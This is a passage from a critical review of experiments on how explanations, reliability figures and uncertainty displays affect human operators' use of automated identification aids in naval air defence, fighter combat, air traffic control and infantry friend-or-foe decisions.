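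The choosers sorted themselves between formats, which creates a second selection problem. The people who picked the table may have been more comfortable with statistics, so the similar scores of 3.35 and 3.46 don't show that the two formats work equally well. Comparing people who chose the single number with people who had to use it is also unfair, because some of the second group would have preferred the table. A better design would ask everyone for their preference first, then give half of them the format they asked for and assign the others a format at random.

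The top row is therefore the only randomised test of the table in this experiment. It favours the table by a wide margin, but only 14 people finished in each group, and the analysis may include fewer. Across the whole experiment, 83 people finished, but the degrees of freedom in the accuracy test imply that Hood analysed 72, and the monograph doesn't explain the difference.

In two other experiments in the monograph, 103 and 157 online workers used advice, given either in words or as a percentage, to decide whether to produce imaginary films. Participants whom Hood had led to feel inexpert followed the advice more when its format changed after practice. The task had no objectively right answers, so the experiments could not measure accuracy.

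### Conflicting figures on trust and dislike

Hood asked participants how much they had relied on the aid and how much they disliked it. Their answers should settle the choice between the distrust explanation and its opposite, but the monograph contradicts itself on both measures. Three of the four reliance questions also ask whether the aid was reliable or worth using, so the reliance score is closer to a measure of trust.

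According to the results chapter, analysts in both experiments rated their reliance on the aid higher when they saw the single number, but the summary at the front reports higher reliance with the table. The results chapter also reports that analysts in the first experiment disliked the aid less when they saw the table, while the conclusion reports that they disliked it more.

Hood's results on reliance in the first experiment conflict, possibly because of a labelling error. Average self-rated reliance was 3.72 out of 7 with the single number and 3.35 with the table, a drop of 0.37. But in Hood's analysis of whether dislike explained the effect of the format on reliance, the table's overall effect is a rise of 0.37. The matching size and opposite signs suggest that the labels for the two formats were swapped in one of the analyses. If the averages are right, the table made people like and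 trust the aid less, which fits the distrust explanation. If the other analysis is right, the table made people like and trust the aid more.

The second experiment has a similar problem. The text reports average errors of 3.90 with the single number and 3.30 with the table, but these are the averages for self-rated reliance. The correct averages, from the appendix on accuracy, are about 4.1 and 3.2, so the finding that people made fewer errors with the table still holds.

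The finding on reliance may not hold, because the labels appear to be swapped in one part of the appendix. The appendix repeats the averages of 3.90 for the single number and 3.30 for the table, then breaks them down by whether people had a choice. Averaging the figures in that breakdown gives the reverse, 3.90 for the table and 3.30 for the single number. The standard errors suggest that the breakdown's labels are the correct ones. Among the people who had a choice and finished, 38 used the single number and 17 the table, and the larger group has the smaller standard error under those labels, as would normally be expected. If they are right, people in the second experiment trusted the aid more when they saw the table, so distrust is a poor explanation for their better scores.

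## What happens when air-defence operators and fighter pilots see the evidence behind an identification?

Unlike Hood's analysts, who had a still photograph and as long as they wanted, air-defence operators have to identify aircraft that keep moving while they decide, and mistakes in either direction can kill people. In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS *Stark* judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held fire, and its attack killed dozens of the crew. In 1988 the captain of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner he had mistaken for an attacker, killing everyone aboard. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, give these two events as the reason for the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme.

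They also explain why identification is hard near a coast. An officer who knew everything about a contact would weigh about twelve cues, many of them ambiguous. Aircraft above 20,000 feet are generally not a threat, and those below 10,000 feet are more likely to be, but many ordinary aircraft fly in between. A low-flying aircraft may slow down to get better targeting information or for an innocent reason. Two or three such cues aren't enough to identify a contact, and an officer learns more from how they change over time than from a single reading.

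### The US Navy's evidence for and against a threat

TADMUS built a prototype decision support system for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the system and reports a test of an early version.

The part closest to an explanation was a panel called Basis for Assessment. The system assessed each *track* (the record of one contact's movements) as a potential threat, a non-threat or unknown. The panel listed the evidence for and against that assessment, what remained unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon. Seeing that assumption written down could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. Officers could also see how well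 the same evidence supported a different assessment.

The designers included contrary evidence because experienced officers in earlier tests had sometimes kept their initial assessment of a track throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later. Those officers had also mixed up track numbers and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The designers therefore used other panels to reduce how much officers had to remember. One plotted a track's altitude and range over time, and another listed the planned responses to it and when to make them.

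Eight teams of expert officers each ran four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with only their usual displays and two with the prototype added. Each mission involved many aircraft in a short time, and many of them were ambiguous. The researchers asked each team at set points which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams named significantly more of the critical tracks with the prototype early in a mission and midway through it. Late in the mission, they did about equally well with or without it, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious.

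Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but they did not warn or illuminate more aircraft with radar. This counts against the prototype merely making officers more aggressive. However, the scores covered only warning, illuminating and defending, so they did not measure attacks on harmless aircraft, the error made by the *Vincennes* crew.

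The teams exchanged basic sensor data by voice less often when they had the prototype, but the difference was barely significant (t = 2.16; the threshold was 2.13). The test's 15 degrees of freedom imply 16 pairs of observations, though there were only eight teams. Pairs from the same team aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the t value implies.

None of these results isolates the effect of the evidence panel, because Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the panels separately. Once a minute, observers noted what the officers were looking at. The officers were looking at the prototype in 66% of these samples, but mostly at the panels showing a track's current data, its flight profile and the planned responses. They rated the evidence panel as substantially helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read the panel. They also rated it highly for avoiding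 attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, though they found the panels that were mostly text harder to use.

An earlier analysis of how such officers assess a situation may explain why they used the panel less than the others. Officers were matching events to something they had seen before in 87% of the exchanges, and building a story to account for what they saw in 12%. A list of evidence for and against helps with building a story, which officers seldom do and presumably can't do in a hurry.

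Another panel used coloured squares to show how closely a track's critical measurements fitted the template of a known threat, much like the reasons a modern classifier could give. Officers didn't like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

The programme's final experiment could not isolate the effect of the evidence panel either. Johnston, Paris and Smith's 1999 plan, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, was to compare eight six-person teams that had neither the prototype nor special training with eight that had both. The training took about five and a half hours and covered decision-making and teamwork. If the second group did better, the training alone could be the reason. Five more teams had used the prototype without the training in 1998, mainly to help the researchers refine the procedure. The researchers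 did plan to track the tactical action officers' eyes, which would at least record how long they looked at each panel.

### Missile zones in air-to-air combat

A written list of evidence would probably suit a fighter pilot even less than it would a ship's officer. British researchers tested a graphical alternative in *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* (1997). Military pilots fought each other in a simulator at ranges too long to see the opposing aircraft. Their cockpit displays combined data from different sources. One version also showed the zones in which the pilot's own missiles and the enemy's missiles would succeed. Another showed only the enemy's zone, and a control version showed neither.

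Pilots attacked best and understood the situation best when they could see both zones, but they evaded best when they could see only the enemy's zone.

The displays explained the tactical situation, namely who could hit whom, rather than a computer's recommendation. The result is still a warning that people can understand a situation better and yet do worse at part of the task. A pilot who can see their own missile zone may be tempted to press on until the enemy is inside it, which would help with attacking but hurt with escaping. If so, the extra zone changed what pilots tried to do as well as what they knew. The head-to-head design makes this harder to judge because an attack fails whenever the opponent evades it, so every score depends partly on the opponent.

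### Graphed sensor values for fighter pilots

Tove Helldin's 2014 experiment is a more direct test of explanation, because software suggested what each object was. Fighter pilots classified objects with three displays:

- text about the object, with no automated support
- the text and an automatic suggestion of the object's class
- the text, the suggestion, and graphs of the sensor values that went into it, including past values and their uncertainty

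The pilots classified the most objects correctly with the graphs and gave that display the highest trust ratings, though they reported slightly more workload with it. Their confidence in their decisions was the same with all three displays. This result is safer than that of the vehicle experiment, where reference images made participants more confident without making them more accurate.

Pilots did better with the graphs than with the suggestion alone, but this is only a ranking. It does not show how much better they did or whether they overruled more of the wrong suggestions. The graphs also gave pilots extra data for classifying the object themselves, so the improvement may not have come from seeing the reasons for the suggestion. Most of the fuller displays in this field have the same problem.

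Trust was highest where accuracy was highest, which is encouraging, but pilots might have rated the graphs just as highly if the classifier had performed poorly.

Pilots took longer to decide with either aided display than with text alone. The graphs can't be the only cause, because the suggestion slowed pilots down even without them. Perhaps pilots formed their own view first and then compared it with the software's. The novices in the vehicle experiment were also slower with an aid. The pilots generally believed that, after longer training, a classification aid would help them decide faster, better and more confidently. The experiment did not test that belief, and its results on speed suggest the opposite.

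Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, draws a similar conclusion from evaluations in several domains. Transparency can improve performance and trust calibration, but it may also increase workload and slow decisions.

### Uncertain tracks and the shift towards "hostile"

In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), Maria Riveiro and colleagues had 22 experienced air traffic operators identify and prioritise targets in an air-defence scenario, where operators have a few minutes for each decision. One group could see how uncertain the sensor data were and the other could not. The thickness of the lines in a graph showed how accurate the sensor values were, a semi-transparent circle covered the area where the aircraft might be, and a number between 0 and 1 gave the quality of the track. These marks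 described the data, whereas the displays that researchers have tested on infantry soldiers showed how far to trust an aid's answer.

The group that saw the uncertainty needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. It also labelled more aircraft hostile or suspect, and gave them higher priorities. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many threats they caught or missed, in their false alarms, or in their confidence. Seeing the uncertainty also did not increase decision time or reported workload.

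Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when they are uncertain and safety is at stake. The drawing might also have contributed, because a circle around an airliner's estimated position can extend past the edge of its air corridor, making an aircraft on a normal route look as if it may have strayed. Testing the same information in another form, such as a number alone, could separate these explanations.

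The experiment may have been too small to show whether accuracy changed when people called more aircraft hostile. If the groups were equal, with 11 people in each, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a real change. Average accuracy can also stay exactly the same while one kind of error replaces another.

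A hypothetical operator labels 80% of hostile aircraft and 10% of harmless ones as hostile. After seeing how uncertain the data are, the operator becomes more suspicious, and the figures rise to 90% and 20%. The table shows the consequences in a balanced test and on a busy air route. d′ measures how well the operator tells hostile aircraft from harmless ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
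| Response bias, c | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| **Test with 50 hostile and 50 harmless aircraft** | | |
| Hostile aircraft missed | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless aircraft called hostile | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| **Air route with 20 hostile and 980 harmless aircraft** | | |
| Hostile aircraft missed | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless aircraft called hostile | 98 | 196 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |

In the balanced test, the uncertainty display leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the operator less likely to miss an attacker, as the *Stark* did, and more likely to mistake a harmless aircraft for a hostile one, as the *Vincennes* did. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this change. On the air route, the operator catches two more attackers but wrongly labels another 98 aircraft as hostile.

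Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the crew does next. If "suspect" only means watching the aircraft more closely or sending a fighter to look at it, a crew expecting an attack might accept many false alarms. A crew with a minute to decide whether to fire, like the Patriot crew in 2003, has fewer chances to correct the label. Raising priorities also causes problems even when nobody fires, because a crew that marks too many aircraft as urgent no longer knows which to deal with first.

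Priority should also depend on more than how uncertain the data are. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale*, interviewed operators who evaluate threats, a task the researchers define as determining a target's intent, capability and opportunity. An operator who doesn't know exactly where an aircraft is has reason to be unsure about its opportunity to attack, but has learned almost nothing about its intent.

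The finding that operators made fewer attempts is ambiguous for a similar reason. Those who saw the uncertainty may have reached a sound judgement with less wavering, or they may have settled on "suspect" and stopped reconsidering.

*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, describes the same gap across the wider literature. Researchers had judged uncertainty displays by measures such as response time and confidence, but had not examined whether the displays helped people understand operational risk better.

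### Experience and confidence

In a later experiment, novices and expert air traffic operators again classified threatening targets from uncertain data. The experts were significantly more confident than the novices but did not differ significantly in performance or speed. They took somewhat longer on average and opened the detailed information about each object more often, which may mean that they had a better picture of the situation. None of the novices reported that the uncertainty display made them more confident.

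Experience affected how people looked at the data and how sure they felt, but it did not clearly affect how well they classified targets. An operator's certainty therefore gives a commander little evidence that the operator has judged the uncertainty correctly.

Chung and Wark found a clearer effect of experience on speed in the studies they reviewed, where uncertainty significantly slowed inexperienced users but not experienced ones. Displays of uncertainty improved decisions on relatively easy tasks but not on harder ones, which is discouraging because operators most need help with hard cases. In one target-identification experiment, people did worse with both a symbol for uncertainty and a written statement of confidence than with the symbol alone. Chung and Wark suspect information overload. Riveiro's display combined lines, circles and a number, so a simpler version might have worked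 as well or better.

They also caution that people do not necessarily decide best with the display they prefer. That caution applies to the Navy officers' high ratings of the evidence panel and to the pilots' hopes for their classification aid.

### Heatmaps for civilian air traffic controllers

The closest recent test on radar professionals comes from civilian air traffic control. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested a visual explanation on 11 experts and 10 students at France's civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts averaged 15 years' operational experience, though most now worked as instructors, and the students were in the final stage of training. Their task was to keep aircraft apart and didn't involve identifying them, but like air-defence operators, they read tracks on a screen and judged a computer's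 proposal.

An algorithm tried many combinations of flight paths and proposed the best one it found. In the plain version, controllers saw the proposed paths and the instructions to give the pilots. The heatmap version also showed the alternatives the algorithm had tried. Green areas marked course changes that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red areas marked changes that brought them closer. If the software proposed a right turn, for instance, a controller could check whether the aircraft could safely turn left instead. Unlike the heatmaps in the hotel experiment, these showed what would happen if the controller did something else, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to overrule the software.

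The researchers estimated workload from brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Estimated workload was significantly lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034). The display accounted for only 1.6% of the total variation in these estimates, but about 90% of the total came from differences between people. The display accounted for about a fifth of the variation within individuals. Participants also said they were more willing to use the tool with the heatmap (p = 0.048), but they did not expect it to improve their work more than the plain version would (p = 0.62).

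In interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap, but experts favoured the plain version and worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. This seems to conflict with the questionnaires, in which the heatmap's effect on willingness did not differ significantly between the two groups. But with only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

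Cartocci and colleagues do not report how accurate the controllers' decisions were or how long they took, so the lower workload is hard to interpret. The heatmap may have made a good solution easier to recognise, or controllers may have seen a green area and stopped checking. Participants thought the heatmap was more valuable for training and planning than for live traffic. Both groups thought AI support would be most useful to controllers on duty if they could call it up when traffic became heavy or complex.

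## Do soldiers tell friend from foe better when shown how far to trust an aid?

An infantry soldier deciding whether to shoot usually doesn't have time to study a heatmap, so researchers have tried much shorter guidance. Some told people beforehand why an aid might make mistakes, some told them how often it was right, and some put a small gauge above the target.

Aids for telling friend from foe can help even when users aren't shown how far to trust them. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested two kinds for Canada's defence research agency. One checks whether a particular target is a friend, and the other tracks where friendly forces are. People did better with either aid than with none, and the two aids helped equally.

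### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

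If a student learns that the software can mistake a tree's shadow for a person, the next false alarm looks like an understandable mistake and not a sign that the aid is useless. This helps if the aid is good, but the student would excuse a bad aid's errors just as readily, because the explanation gives their cause and not their frequency. Shadows might cause errors on 5% of slides with one aid and 40% with another.

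Students given the explanation relied more on aids even when that reliance wasn't warranted, which suggests that they mostly used the explanation as a reason to be lenient about errors. An explanation like this could still help someone spot wrong answers if the cause is visible, since a student who notices a heavy shadow can look again.

Whether leniency helps depends on which mistakes people are already making. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), an earlier experiment from the same research group, 91 students judged 226 slides of Fort Sill. Some had no aid, and the others had one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, with averages of 27% and 13%. These percentages must be shares of the opportunities for each mistake, because an aid that is wrong on 10% of slides can't mislead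 anyone on 27% of them.

An aid that is usually right gives students many more chances to overrule it wrongly (disuse) than to follow it wrongly (misuse). If the average rates applied at every level of reliability, a student with the 90%-reliable aid would wrongly overrule it on about 12 of every 100 slides and wrongly follow it on about 3. With the 60%-reliable aid, the figures would be about 8 and 11. The two mistakes would be equally common at about 68% reliability. So although misuse had the higher rate, students with the best aid probably lost more through disuse. An explanation that made them more lenient toward the aid could have improved their scores, but it would have hurt students with the worst aid.

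### What "unknown" means

Canadian researchers studied a friend-identification device in which a unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Bryant (2009) explains in *Combat Identification (15au)* that the device can confirm friends but not enemies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working. A failed transponder was also one reason the Patriot crew misidentified the British Tornado in 2003.

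A soldier who gets no reply needs to know how likely the target is to be an enemy. That depends on how often the device fails and what share of the people in the area are friendly. The table shows three invented cases. In each, the soldier checks 100 people and 10% of friendly transponders fail.

| People the soldier checks | "Unknown" responses | Share of those that are enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 55 | 91% |
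| 90 friends, 10 enemies | 19 | 53% |
| 50 friends, 10 enemies, 40 civilians | 55 | 18% |

The device works equally well in all three cases, but treating "unknown" as "enemy" would be right nine times in ten in the first and less than one time in five in the last. A manufacturer could accurately report how often transponders fail, but not how far soldiers should trust "unknown" on a particular patrol. "Unknown" is therefore harder to interpret than the suggestions in the vehicle experiments, which at least named a type of vehicle.

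Another experiment that Bryant describes suggests why unreliable signs of a friend are especially dangerous. Participants played an infantry soldier in a video-game simulation and had to shoot only enemies, whom they could recognise by uniform, equipment, behaviour and the response of an identification system. They shot more friends when a conspicuous sign of a friend became unreliable, so that friends sometimes looked like enemies. When the signs of an enemy became unreliable, they shot fewer enemies but no more friends. A transponder's reply is a sign of a friend, so its failures are likely to lead soldiers to shoot friends.

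The reliability of such a device also matters when soldiers fire real weapons. In Kogler's *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), 12 military police soldiers completed live-fire scenarios using a rifle-mounted identification system that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the system's reliability had significant effects. Kogler varied the system's reliability but, unlike the Canadian researchers, did not also vary what participants were told about it.

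### Telling people how reliable "unknown" is

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto led this part of the Canadian project. In its first experiment, published in 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told some participants the aid's true reliability and left others to estimate it from experience. The researchers needed a measure that would show whether people relied on the aid as much as they should.

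They adapted signal detection theory for the purpose. Here a hit means shooting an enemy and a false alarm means shooting a friend, so sensitivity (d′) is how well someone tells enemies from friends, and not how well they tell right advice from wrong. Response bias (c) is their readiness to shoot, with negative values meaning more ready. The theory also gives the best possible bias for a given situation. In its standard form, leaving aside any rewards for correct decisions,

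β = (share of friends ÷ share of enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

best c = ln β ÷ d′

where the shares are those among "unknown" targets. Someone who is readier to shoot than this is relying on "unknown" too much, and someone who is less ready is relying on it too little.

Suppose a soldier's d′ from looking at targets is 1.5 and both mistakes are equally bad. If 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, the best c is −0.92, a strong leaning towards shooting. If only 60% are enemies, it is −0.27. A soldier who is unaware of the aid's reliability and uses the same c in both situations must be relying on the aid too much or too little in at least one of them.

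But the result depends heavily on how bad each error is. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best c in the 80% case rises from −0.92 to zero. An experimenter can use points to set how much each error counts, but participants may still weigh the errors by their own values. Someone who hates the idea of killing a comrade, even in a game, would appear to distrust the aid when they were only being careful about shooting.

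Bryant reports that participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability themselves, but those who were told how reliable it was trusted and relied on it appropriately. This is the clearest evidence that disclosing reliability helps. It fits the theory, because knowing the aid's overall reliability is enough to set one's readiness to shoot correctly. Bryant's summary doesn't report the number of participants, the reliability levels or the size of the effect.

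Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But belief in the aid's reliability was not strongly correlated with reliance on it. Bryant infers that trust links the two. This would fit the pattern, because correlations shrink along a chain. If each link had a correlation of 0.5, the two ends would have a correlation of only 0.25. But correlations alone can't establish the order of causes, and people might equally have come to trust the aid because they had been using it.

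Laboratory aids differ from real prototypes in how the user activates them and how they give their response. A second experiment found that these differences affected how much participants trusted the aid, but generally not how much they relied on it.

### Putting the reliability on the display

A soldier might forget a reliability figure given in a briefing, and the figure would go out of date if conditions changed. In the third Canadian experiment, published in 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson therefore tested ways of showing reliability on the aid's display. They compared a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell with a display that showed reliability as a proportion. They also tested whether to combine reliability with the identification or show the two separately.

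According to Bryant, people relied on the aid more appropriately when its answer was combined with an indication of how doubtful that answer was. Someone who reads a faded symbol sees both at once, whereas a separate gauge is easy to ignore in a hurry.

The dimming graphic also improved sensitivity, which here measures how well people told enemies from friends. This is more surprising, because the aid's overall reliability doesn't show whether a particular person is a friend. Perhaps people could read the graphic faster than a proportion, which left them more time to look at the target. Seeing the target better would raise sensitivity even if they were no better at judging the aid.

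### A gauge above the target

The US Army's Soldier Center used virtual reality to test a gauge that changed from one target to the next. The test built on the center's earlier experiment, reported in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022). In that experiment, 41 male active-duty soldiers decided whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy, with a box around the figure, with a soft highlight on it, and with no aid. Neither marking showed any uncertainty, and the simulation wrongly marked some civilians to imitate the limitations of real systems.

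The second experiment, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), involved 36 active-duty soldiers. In each trial, a simulated soldier walked briskly towards the participant along an urban street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The only clue to the figure's identity was its camouflage, which mixed a friendly and an enemy pattern. One of the two patterns made up 100%, 65% or 51% of the mix. Participants also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

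Each soldier worked with three displays:

- a box around the figure
- the box, with a bar above it that filled up as the estimated threat rose from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy"
- the box, with a row of ten dots that filled up in the same way

The estimate changed ten times a second, and became more accurate and less variable as the figure came closer. Larger jumps meant that the estimate was less certain. This design came from *hypothetical outcome plots*, which show a rapid series of possible values instead of an error bar. The dots were based on evidence that people understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage. Gardony and colleagues predicted that both gauges would improve accuracy and that the dots would work best.

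Neither prediction came true. There was little evidence that the display affected the overall error rate. Soldiers were wrong about 27% of the figures in unmixed camouflage, 30% of those with a 65% pattern and 48% of those with a 51% pattern, which is close to guessing. They were also wrong more often about figures that started farther away (40%) than about nearer ones (30%).

The analysis covers 29 of the 36 soldiers. The researchers removed four for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data. They then removed 16 blocks of trials in which soldiers seemed drowsy based on eye tracking, which left three more soldiers with no data.

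### More friends mistaken for enemies

The gauges did seem to change which errors soldiers made, at least with figures in unmixed camouflage. With the box alone, soldiers were wrong less often when they answered "enemy" than when they answered "friendly". Gardony and colleagues call this a conservative bias and attribute it to military training in avoiding friendly fire. With either gauge, the bias disappeared for distant figures but not for near ones. They conclude that soldiers trusted the gauges more when they couldn't see well.

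The bias disappeared because the "enemy" answers got worse. The first two columns of percentages below are the researchers' own. The last two are rough estimates derived from those, assuming that half the figures were enemies.

| Start | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong | Friends called enemies (estimate) | Enemies called friends (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
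| Near | Box | 10% | 34% | 6% | 49% |
| Near | Bar | 10% | 27% | 7% | 34% |
| Near | Dots | 5% | 28% | 3% | 38% |
| Far | Box | 18% | 38% | 10% | 55% |
| Far | Bar | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Far | Dots | 33% | 37% | 29% | 42% |

For distant figures, the share of "enemy" answers that were wrong roughly doubled with either gauge, while the share of "friendly" answers that were wrong hardly changed. On these estimates, the bar helped soldiers recognise 16 more of every 100 distant enemies but also led them to mistake 29 more of every 100 friends for enemies, which is a poor trade-off for a device meant to prevent friendly fire.

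The bar's effect also looks worse than a simple increase in readiness to shoot. Soldiers with the box had an estimated d′ of about 1.2 for distant figures. If the bar had only removed their caution, they would have mistaken about 28% of friends for enemies and the same share of enemies for friends. With the bar, both error rates were an estimated 39%.

The researchers' table sorts errors by the soldier's answer, so their report of fewer errors on "enemy vs friendly targets" means that "enemy" answers were wrong less often, not that soldiers were better at recognising enemies. The other results confirm this. If the table sorted errors by the figure's true identity, soldiers would have answered "enemy" for about 57% of the figures in unmixed camouflage. They actually did so for 34%, close to the 36% expected if it sorted errors by answer. Their "enemy" answers were usually right because they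 gave so few of them, and with the box they probably missed about half the enemies.

The table also contains misprints. The 95% interval for wrong "enemy" answers with the bar and a distant figure runs from 1% to 22%, which excludes the reported average of 39%. It is almost identical to the interval for near figures, so someone may have copied it from there. The average is probably correct, since the table gives the difference between "enemy" and "friendly" errors in that condition as zero, and the average for "friendly" errors is also 39%. The difference for the dots is missing a minus sign.

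None of these changes is certain. For distant figures, the interval for the rate of wrong "enemy" answers is 6% to 34% with the box and 20% to 47% with the dots, so the two overlap considerably. The interval for the original bias on distant figures also just includes zero. The researchers report that the bias was present with one display and absent with the others, but they report no direct test of whether it changed between displays.

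If the shift is real, greater trust is only one possible explanation. The researchers infer it from the errors and report no ratings of trust. A half-filled bar means the software can't distinguish friend from enemy, but a soldier might read it as a moderate threat. A gauge that keeps moving towards "enemy" might also put people on alert. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant describes, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village. Those expecting a threat reported more hostile contacts and made marginally more false alarms, but were no more accurate at recognising real enemies. Riveiro's air traffic operators also labelled more aircraft hostile when they could see how uncertain the data were.

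The gauges may have helped soldiers judge near figures. The estimates suggest that with either gauge, soldiers missed fewer enemies and mistook friends for enemies about as rarely as without one. Gardony and colleagues argue that soldiers relied on their own eyes at this distance. If soldiers did use the gauges, the results were better than for distant figures, though these differences are also too small to be sure of.

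### Quick decisions from an early estimate

Soldiers' response to time pressure may explain why the gauges improved accuracy so little. In the 2022 experiment, soldiers took an average of 15.7 seconds to decide, which the researchers considered unrealistically slow. For the new experiment, Gardony and colleagues added a running score and a 0.5% chance that any trial would end early, with an enemy opening fire or a friend vanishing. They also moved the farther starting point from 100 metres to 75. The average decision time fell to 3.3 seconds.

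A person walking briskly covers about six metres in that time, so soldiers typically answered while the figure was still about 70 metres away. The gauge improved only as the figure approached, so they were using it when it was near its least accurate. Waiting would have given them a better estimate and a clearer view, but at a greater risk of being shot. A gauge that could display "wait two seconds" might suit the task better than one that shows a fluctuating number from the start.

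The researchers couldn't test whether the gauges sped up or slowed down decisions. A coding error had added a variable delay of about a second to the response times for distant figures, so they left response times out of the analysis.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of suggesting an answer. The plain box only marked the figure, whereas the gauges suggested an identity and showed how certain it was. No condition used a box labelled simply "friend" or "enemy", so the extra errors on distant figures could have come from soldiers following a bad suggestion, which they might have followed even more often if the display had hidden its uncertainty.

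### What a fielded aid would have to know

The US Defense Department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI calls for "algorithm confidence metrics" as part of ensuring soldiers' trust, as Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025) note. In *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, a perspective paper on headsets for soldiers, police and rescuers, Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) argue that common approaches to explanation suit such work badly because they often rely on people's opinions of a system or on explanations produced offline.

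In the experiments, the researchers knew the aid's reliability because they had chosen it. An aid used in the field would have to estimate its own reliability as the mix of friends, enemies and civilians changed. Canadian researchers are preparing to study Cognitive Shadow, software that models experts' decision strategies and makes such an estimate. To provide a baseline, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues had 35 people assess threats without the software in three simulated maritime surveillance scenarios. If an aid's estimate is too high, showing it could encourage the same undeserved trust that Dzindolet's students placed in an aid whose errors they thought they understood.

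## Does showing an aid's reasoning help operators reject its wrong advice?

The US soldiers' gauges showed the software's confidence but not its reasons. Chan tested written reasons in the 2017 ship-identification experiment. Level 1 showed only coloured threat indicators, level 2 added the reasons and level 3 added predictions. The 27 participants worked for Australia's defence science organisation and had answered an advertisement on its intranet. They had little or no experience of identifying ships, but nearly all had finished tertiary education and more than three-quarters could program.

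Participants had to decide whether each ship was friendly, neutral or suspect. After about 45 minutes of training, they identified 20 ships with each display, not counting two for practice. The aid based its advice on the camera, radar and electronic sensor of an uninhabited aircraft. It could not use the radar on the participant's own ship or the signals that vessels broadcast about their name, type and speed. Participants could see both on the same screen. For six of the 20 ships, this extra information showed that the aid was wrong, so participants could detect its mistakes only by looking outside its panel.

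| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected and ship correctly identified | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14.2% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Seconds taken to accept right advice | 24.8 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| Seconds taken to reject wrong advice | 25.6 | 33.1 | 33.0 |

With each added layer of information, people accepted right advice significantly more often, but their rejection of wrong advice did not change significantly. Converted to counts, the percentages mean that the 27 people together wrongly overruled the aid 61 times at level 1, 24 times at level 2 and 9 times at level 3. They wrongly accepted its advice 23, 35 and 25 times.

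Overall accuracy rose with each display level, but that figure alone doesn't show that the whole improvement came from cases in which the aid was right. The aid was right 70% of the time, so overall accuracy at level 1 was 0.7 × 83.9% + 0.3 × 82.7%, or about 83.5%. The same calculation gives 88.3% at level 2 and 92.8% at level 3. Participants did better than the aid with every display, since accepting all of its advice would have scored 70%.

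The reasons described what the aircraft's sensors had found, so they could not show that the ship's own radar contradicted the advice. Chan suggests that people may also want a stronger argument before they overrule advice that comes with reasons. Consistent with this, participants took over 7 seconds longer to reject wrong advice when it came with reasons, but did not reject it more often.

Participants took longer to accept wrong advice than right advice. Accepting wrong advice took an average of 51 seconds at level 1, 47 at level 2 and 30 at level 3. These averages come from few decisions and vary widely, but they suggest that participants were still checking the advice and found these ships hard to identify.

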